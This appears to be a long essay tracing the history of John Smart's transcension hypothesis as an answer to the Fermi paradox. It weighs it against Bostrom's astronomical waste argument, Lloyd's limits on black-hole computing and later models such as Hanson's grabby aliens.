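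A better biological comparison for those might be cancer, in which a cell escapes the body's control, multiplies and spreads. A human body has some 30 trillion cells, and more than half of all people never get a cancer diagnosis, so the lifetime failure rate must be well below one cell in a trillion. Development can evidently be as reliable as Smart needs. But bodies achieve this because damaged cells destroy themselves and immune cells kill many of the rest, and natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve both defenses. Civilizations light-years apart have no shared defense of this kind. One of them could build it only by spreading through the galaxy, which would make that civilization the exception. Leitl made a similar point to Prisco, saying that the only scenario he knew of that fitted quiet, unexpansive aliens was a "singleton", a single power in control of everything.

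The same reader objected that people raised in different cultures turn out very differently, which should not happen if development determines the outcome. Smart replied that culture adds unpredictable variety on top of a predictable plan. That is reasonable, but launching a probe looks much more like a product of culture than a developmental process like aging. Smart leaves some room for exceptions in the 2012 abstract, where he expects young civilizations to produce "brief broadcasts or subtle forms of galactic engineering" in small parts of a few galaxies. But a self-replicating probe, unlike a broadcast, keeps going after its makers leave.

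### More grams

Even if Smart is right about compression, and every leading system gets more computation out of each gram and joule, a second gram would still double the total computation.

`operations per second = (operations per joule) × (joules per second)`

Miniaturization raises the first factor and expansion raises the second. A brain uses far more power per gram than the Sun, but the Sun's total output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts could run about 2 × 10²⁵ brains at 20 watts each. The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of that light, so a civilization that relies on the sunlight reaching its own planet cannot use the rest, however advanced its computers are.

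Bostrom's contribution to the symposium estimated how many potential lives such restraint would lose. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003), the later journal version, assumed that the Virgo Supercluster contains 10¹³ stars, that a planet-sized computer at each star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ simulated people at a time, so each century of delay in settling it would lose about 10³⁸ potential lives, or 10²⁹ per second. With ten billion biological people per star instead, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives per second.

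Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care much more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so cutting the risk of never colonizing them by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. He counts as an existential risk anything that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life from Earth. By that standard, transcension would be a catastrophe unless life in inner space were worth as much as colonizing all those stars. Bostrom begins the paper by lamenting that "unused energy is being flushed down black holes", while Smart proposes that we enter them.

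Bostrom's motive for expansion doesn't depend on curiosity, so it holds even if distant space offers little information. He was writing about what we ought to do, and aliens may not be utilitarians, but he points out that the same motive follows from any view on which good lives add up and later ones count as much as earlier ones. Smart's explanation requires every civilization to reject all such views or to find something better to do with its matter at home.

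Kurzweil thought intelligence would grow both inward and outward, as it already does. Engineers shrink transistors and also make more chips every year. He expected inward growth to dominate until it reached a barrier somewhere below the scale of atoms. After that, intelligence would expand outward, saturating the solar system in the 22nd century and then spreading beyond it.

Mathematically, there is good reason for inward growth to come first. Even at the speed of light, the volume within reach grows only as the cube of time, while computers have doubled in power about every two years, so Smart's trend would easily outpace expansion for as long as it lasted. But Seth Lloyd of MIT calculated that computers in 2000 were about forty orders of magnitude short of the physical limit and would reach it in 250 years if the doubling continued, which he thought highly unlikely. A civilization that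 reached the limit would still have billions of years in which it could grow only outward.

### What a black hole would add

Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), also makes it possible to ask what a civilization would gain by compressing its computers all the way to a black hole. His starting point is a result from quantum mechanics: a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A computer can therefore perform at most

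`2E/πħ operations per second`

If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer were available as energy (E = mc²), the limit would be 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Density does not appear in the formula. Lloyd compared a kilogram that fills a liter with the same kilogram at the black-hole limit:

| One-kilogram computer | One liter | Black hole |
|---|---|---|
| Size | about 10 cm across | radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ m |
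| Operations per second | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Memory | 2 × 10³¹ bits | 4 × 10¹⁶ bits |
| Time for a signal to cross or go around | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ s | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ s |
| Flips per bit in that time | about 10¹⁰ | less than 1 |

Compression speeds up communication. In the one-liter computer, each bit flips ten billion times before a signal can get across, so it suits problems that split into many separate parts. In the black hole, every bit can affect every other within about one operation, which suits problems where each step depends on the one before. But compression also reduces memory by a factor of more than 500 trillion, and the hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after some 10³² operations. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* (2005) gives a tighter limit of about 10⁴⁷ operations per second for a one-kilogram black hole, and again finds no advantage over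 the one-liter computer.

Lloyd warned that nobody may ever reach these limits, and that the black-hole computer may be impossible. Even the one-liter computer would be at a billion degrees, like a piece of the Big Bang. To run at full speed, it would need an energy throughput of 4 × 10²⁶ watts just to remove its errors, slightly more than the Sun's entire output.

Smart's best answer is that a kilogram is far too little mass. In Lloyd's formulas, a black hole's memory grows with the square of its mass, and its lifetime with the cube. Above about 6 × 10¹⁴ kilograms, the mass of an asteroid several kilometers wide, a black hole would hold more memory than the same mass of matter at a kilogram per liter, and it would last many millions of times the present age of the universe. At the mass of the Earth, it would hold ten billion times as much memory as that matter. A reply from the nearest star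 would take more than eight years, so a colony there could never share a train of thought with such a mind.

Lloyd's scheme for programming a black hole relies on the unproven idea that the hole processes whatever falls in and releases the result as it evaporates. If the hole were as heavy as the Earth, anyone outside would have to wait far longer than the current age of the universe for the result. The wait might not matter to a civilization living inside the hole, but no known physics suggests that one could live there.

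Slow signals give a mind a good reason to stay in one place, but not to leave the rest of the galaxy's matter where it is, since machines could go out and bring it back. Doubling a black hole's mass would double its operations per second and quadruple its memory, although signals would take twice as long to go around it. A civilization that had chosen to compute with black holes would therefore have more reason than most to collect more matter, unless it valued speed above everything else.

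## From the essay to the transcension hypothesis, 2003 to 2026

Smart first set out his embryo analogy at length in *Evo Devo Universe?*, a chapter he wrote in 2008 that appeared in NASA's *Cosmos and Culture* (Smart, 2009). In it he tried to extend cosmology with ideas from biology and the study of computation, and only a small part concerns the Fermi paradox. Smart argues that the universe processes information, that it evolves and develops much as an organism does, and that its civilizations end as something like black holes, through which it reproduces. He admits that each of these claims is more speculative than the one before.

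### Identical twins

The name comes from evolutionary developmental biology, or "evo-devo", which studies how the growth and evolution of organisms shape each other. Smart drops the hyphen to separate his own "speculative philosophy" from the science. He uses "evolution" for unpredictable change that creates variety, and "development" for predictable change that follows a life cycle.

His main example is identical twins, whose fingerprints and fine brain wiring differ because these depend on many small accidents during growth. The twins still look alike, mature at about the same rate and tend to have similar lifespans. In *The transcension hypothesis*, Smart applies this to two universes that begin with identical physical constants. The universes would produce different species, technologies and knowledge, but their civilizations would pass through the same stages. One could therefore predict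 that a civilization will turn inward, as one can predict that a child will reach puberty, but not what music it will make.

This gives Smart a reason to expect every civilization to follow one path, a reason missing from Prisco's summary of the 2002 essay. Part of it is heredity between universes, which he had already raised at Stanford. The other part is convergence, which doesn't require universes to have offspring. The paleontologist Simon Conway Morris has documented many traits that evolved several times independently, such as eyes and jointed limbs. Fast swimmers become streamlined because water resists motion in the same way everywhere. If dense computing were the best design under the laws of physics, civilizations might all arrive at it too.

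Convergence is the better argument, but it rarely extends to every species in an environment. The sea contains streamlined tuna and dolphins, and also crabs, jellyfish and sponges. Smart needs a pattern with almost no exceptions, but the biological cases show only that certain solutions are common.

Smart counts a process as developmental if it is predictable, given a good theory or experience of earlier cycles. Biologists can predict how an embryo will grow because they have watched many embryos. Nobody has watched a second civilization, or seen how this one ends, so calling transcension "developmental" mostly restates the prediction. Smart also estimates that less than 5 percent of biological change is developmental at the genetic level. In the slime mold *Dictyostelium*, for example, the genes that direct development make up perhaps 2 to 3 percent of about 13,000. By his estimate, most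 of what we observe should be unpredictable, so he needs a specific reason to treat a civilization's final destination as an exception.

The NASA chapter offers one new piece of evidence for the black hole as the next step. Smart lists the forces that hold each kind of computing system together, which get weaker as the systems get more advanced: nuclear forces in matter, chemical bonds in molecules, weaker bonds between cells, adjustable connections in brains, and the control of electron flow in computers. He puts black holes at the end of the list because gravity is the weakest binding force. But gravity is weak only between small or widely separated masses. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7 percent of the fuel's mass as energy, while matter spiraling into a black hole can release 6 to about 40 percent. Binding energy therefore rises steeply at the step to black holes, the one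 Smart wants to predict.

Smart himself called the evo devo universe a "just so" story and "a self-selected and suspicious fantasy" to treat with caution until someone could evaluate it more objectively.

### Black holes as meeting places

In the chapter, Smart also proposed that civilizations meet after they disappear. Each would have seen only part of what there is to know, so he expected them to compare what they had learned, compete and cooperate, and then help to make new universes. He likened this to the monthly competition among eggs in a human ovary.

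The meeting relies on two pieces of astronomy. First, the accelerating expansion of the universe will isolate our galaxy, Andromeda and their small neighbors from other galaxies. According to a forecast that Smart cites, they will merge into a single galaxy in 50 to 100 billion years. Second, time runs slowly near a black hole, so a civilization there might find the wait very short. Smart calls this "one way time travel". If each of the two large galaxies produces between one civilization and a million, between two and two million civilizations would meet.

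The time travel works only for someone who stays outside the hole. The black hole at the center of our galaxy has about four million times the mass of the Sun. To experience 50 billion years as one year, a civilization would have to hover about half a meter above its horizon, against a pull some 20 quadrillion times the Earth's gravity. Anyone who fell into the simplest kind of black hole, one that doesn't rotate, would see only a limited stretch of the outside world's future, although Smart claims that external clocks run arbitrarily fast as seen from inside. They would reach the center within about a minute in a hole as massive as our galaxy's, and in less than a ten-billionth of a second in one with the mass of the Earth. The equations for a rotating black hole allow a falling observer to see the whole future of the universe outside, but the same effect would concentrate incoming radiation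 until it destroyed the observer.

Small black holes would also be unlikely to meet. When galaxies merge, their stars almost never collide because they are so far apart, and a hole the size of a marble is a far smaller target than a star. In Smart's alternative, which he thought less likely, civilizations travel to the galaxy's central black hole, "like salmon swimming home". This would let them meet, but it assumes that mature civilizations can cross tens of thousands of light-years, which makes it harder to explain why none has passed through here.

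Smart used the meeting to argue for a rule against sending messages. If civilizations benefit from comparing independent views of the universe, a message that allows no reply leaves everyone with less to learn, because it makes its recipients more like the sender. He expected all advanced civilizations to discover this and obey a "No-Broadcasting Directive". His argument is a version of the zoo hypothesis that gives advanced civilizations a reason to avoid contact.

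The argument for the rule is only as strong as the argument for the meeting. It also isn't obvious that messages reduce variety, because a civilization could combine foreign ideas with its own to create something neither civilization would have produced alone. In 2008 Smart wrote that one-way messages "must always" reduce variety and predicted that information theory would one day prove it. By 2012 he wrote only that they "may provably" do so.

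### The 2010 meeting and the 2012 paper

Smart first presented the idea to an academic audience in October 2010, at Chicheley Hall, the Royal Society's center in Buckinghamshire, England. He recalls that the highlight was a debate about whether people should send messages to other civilizations. The Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev, who had been sending greetings to nearby stars with a large radio telescope since 1999, argued that they should. Brin wanted international discussion first. Zaitsev had not asked anyone's permission, so on Earth, the only planet we can check, broadcasting began before there was an agreed rule. Smart could reply that his directive binds only mature civilizations.

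The paper that grew out of the talk appeared in *Acta Astronautica* in September 2012. Science writers often treat it and the 2002 essay as one proposal. For instance, Williams (2022), in *Episode 3 The Transcension Hypothesis*, says that Smart first proposed the hypothesis in the essay. This is fair for the central idea, but the surviving records from 2002 confirm very little of the later detail.

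| Claim | June 2002 | 2008 chapter | 2012 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilizations leave soon after they become able to expand or make contact | Confirmed by Prisco | Yes | Yes |
| Leading systems need less matter, energy, space and time | Only the term MEST confirmed | Yes | Yes |
| The departure is into inner space | Unconfirmed; recorded in 2003 | Yes | Yes |
| The endpoint resembles a black hole | Unconfirmed; recorded in 2003 | Yes | Yes |
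| Leakage signals stop | Unconfirmed | Yes | Yes |
| Civilizations meet and merge through black holes | No record | Yes | Yes |
| Ethics forbids one-way messages | No record | Yes | Yes |
| An inner "galactic transcension zone" has too few living planets | No record | – | Yes |

The leakage test may well be older than 2002. In the 2008 chapter, Smart refers readers to a fuller account of it in an essay he dates to 2000. But he later revised his web essays, so the date alone doesn't show what the original contained. Smart had added the meeting of civilizations and the rule against messages by 2008, and the map of the galaxy seems to be the main addition of 2012.

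In a version of *The transcension hypothesis* that circulated in November 2011, Smart accepts that complex systems regularly spread into neighboring territory, as life spread from the sea to the land, and he expects intelligent robots to colonize the solar system soon. He holds that such expansion always stops at some limit, after which the next advance happens somewhere smaller. This fits the history of life better than claiming that nothing expands. But life stopped at the edge of the Earth because it had no way to leave, and robots that had settled the outer solar system would already have most of what they needed to go further.

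The paper also makes an argument about messages based on distance. If civilizations transcend soon after they invent radio, few will have time for a conversation. Smart's dates imply 140 years between the two events for the Earth, which is long enough to send a question and receive an answer from at most 70 light-years away. Several thousand stars lie within that distance, and one of them would need to have a civilization at the same brief stage. Anyone who wanted to be heard would therefore have to send messages or probes without expecting a reply, which Smart thinks ethics forbids.

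### What could count against it

In the 2011 version, Smart concedes that proving the hypothesis with today's science "may be impossible", but he thinks astronomers can test parts of it. His boldest prediction, in *The transcension hypothesis*, is that leakage signals should cease "without exception".

Suppose astronomers found 20 planets leaking signals and watched them for 30 years. If each planet leaks for 140 years, about four should stop in that time, and the chance that none does is less than 1 percent. If all 20 signals continued, that would be strong evidence against Smart's hypothesis, at least with his dates.

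Even a single discovery would be informative, because long-lived signals are easier to detect. If 999 of every thousand civilizations leaked signals for 140 years and the other one leaked them for a million, about seven in eight of the civilizations leaking at any given moment would be the long-lived kind. The first civilization that astronomers find by its leakage is therefore likely to be an exception to Smart's rule, if there are any exceptions.

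No search up to 2026 has confirmed a signal, so astronomers have no sample of civilizations to watch. This is weak evidence that such civilizations are absent, because our galaxy could contain many planets that leak radio signals as the Earth does, and present surveys would miss nearly all of them. In 2025, Sofia Sheikh and colleagues calculated how far away a civilization with our present instruments could detect the Earth. It could detect our most powerful planetary radar from up to 12,000 light-years, but that radar's beam is narrow and intermittent. It could detect our mobile phone networks from about four light-years, just short of the nearest star.

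A long-lived, powerful beacon would count against the rule on messages, since only a mature civilization could have kept it running. Smart allows for brief broadcasts by young civilizations, so a short signal would not refute him.

In 2012 Smart added the prediction that planets with signs of life are much rarer in an inner ring of the galaxy's habitable zone, which he calls the "galactic transcension zone", than they are further out. Earth-like planets formed earlier towards the galactic center, so civilizations there should have had more time to transcend. He calls the shortage the "missing planets problem". If planets with signs of life turned out to be at least as common in the inner ring, that would count against his hypothesis.

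The shortage could easily be too small to notice. Transcension removes a living planet only if its life produces a civilization, which took well over three billion years on Earth. If one living planet in a thousand ever produces one, transcension would remove at most 0.1 percent of them. For signs of life to be "much" rarer in the inner ring, most living planets there must already have produced civilizations.

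Astronomers also have other reasons to expect fewer living planets towards the center of the galaxy. Smart relies on a model of the habitable zone by Charles Lineweaver and colleagues, which puts the zone's inner edge where exploding stars become common enough to threaten complex life. Such a decline would fit that model as well as it fits Smart's idea.

Gravity offers a way to tell the two apart, though Smart's abstract does not mention it. When a planet the size of the Earth crosses in front of a star like the Sun, it blocks about one part in 12,000 of the star's light. A black hole of the same mass would block essentially none, but it would bend the light of a more distant star exactly as the planet would, an effect called microlensing. If planets in the inner galaxy were missing from counts of crossings but present in microlensing counts, the difference would be hard to explain with ordinary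 astronomy. If they were missing from both, they probably never formed. NASA's Roman Space Telescope is designed to find planets towards the galactic center by both methods, although most of those it finds crossing their stars will be much larger than the Earth.

None of this has been possible so far. Astronomers have not confirmed signs of life on any planet outside the solar system, so they cannot compare how common such signs are in two regions. The small planets whose atmospheres they can study are mostly within about a hundred light-years of us, while the inner edge of Lineweaver's zone is some 4,000 light-years closer to the galactic center than we are.

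Smart's migrating civilizations would also be detectable through microlensing, as compact masses moving toward the galactic center. Surveys have already found a few candidate objects of roughly Earth's mass without a host star. Astronomers think they are planets ejected from their systems, though microlensing alone couldn't distinguish them from black holes. Ejected planets should move in all directions, so a general drift inward would be hard to explain without something like the migration Smart proposed.

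### The cold edge of the galaxy

In 2005, Ćirković and the computer scientist Robert Bradbury started from nearly the same premise as Smart and sent civilizations the opposite way. They relied on the historian Steven Dick's "Intelligence Principle", which Smart also adopted in 2008. It holds that the drive to maintain and improve knowledge and intelligence is the central force in cultural evolution. A civilization that follows it wants as much computation as possible from its energy, and for that it should keep cool. By Landauer's result, a power supply P at temperature T can pay for at most

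`P / (kT ln 2) bit erasures per second`

so a computer at 10 degrees above absolute zero can erase 30 times as many bits per joule as one at room temperature. The galaxy gets colder away from its crowded center. Ćirković and Bradbury therefore expected advanced civilizations to migrate outward to the rim, and they thought that searches had failed partly because astronomers were looking in the wrong places.

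Their proposal has practical advantages over Smart's. It uses only known physics, and its civilizations remain in ordinary space, where they must give off waste heat that telescopes could detect. It also shows that wanting to compute efficiently doesn't by itself imply moving into black holes.

Still, the same formula supports one of Smart's better arguments. Deep space never gets colder than the cosmic background radiation, at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, but a black hole with the mass of the Earth would theoretically be at only 0.02 degrees. A computer that could cool itself to that temperature and dump its waste heat into the hole could erase over 100 times as many bits per joule as one at the temperature of deep space. But this is a reason for a civilization to use a nearby black hole for cooling while staying outside it.

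### Later responses

The philosopher Nick Land welcomed Smart's idea in the essay "Implosion", where he contrasted the inward path with the spaceships of classic science fiction. Researchers on the Fermi paradox have mostly focused on how many civilizations could behave this way.

In 2021, the economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues published a model that divides aliens into "loud" ones, which expand quickly and visibly change the space they occupy, and "quiet" ones, which do not. Humanity seems to have appeared early in the history of the universe, and they explain this by supposing that loud aliens will eventually fill the space where later species might have arisen. In their model, loud civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and we don't see them because they expand almost as fast as the light they emit travels.

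Hanson and colleagues also asked how many quiet civilizations there could be if loud ones develop from them. We can expect even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if the chance that a quiet one turns loud is below about one in 10,000. Transcension could in principle make the chance that low, but they treat such a low figure as bad news for anyone hoping to find other civilizations nearby.

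In a 2025 paper on "radical mundanity", the astrophysicist Robin Corbet classed transcension among the extreme explanations. Corbet prefers a galaxy with a modest number of civilizations, none of them able or willing to build on an astronomical scale. A limit on technology answers the objection about exceptions better than a shared preference does, because it would apply to every civilization. But the limit would have to be low, because Tipler's probes needed only the rockets people already had in 1980 and machines that can copy themselves.

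In 2021, Smart extended the hypothesis to morality. He argued that networks of intelligent beings become more ethical and empathic as they grow more complex, and that the machine intelligence that follows biological life will be more self-restrained than people could ever be. If so, mature civilizations would refrain from filling the galaxy partly for ethical reasons. He acknowledged that there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs".

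The Acceleration Studies Foundation now calls the inward trend "densification and dematerialization". Its website, updated in 2025, lists another paper by Smart, from 2016, on the hypothesis's key assumptions. There, the foundation says it believes the data show an inner-space future, but admits that science "has yet to validate" the processes behind it.
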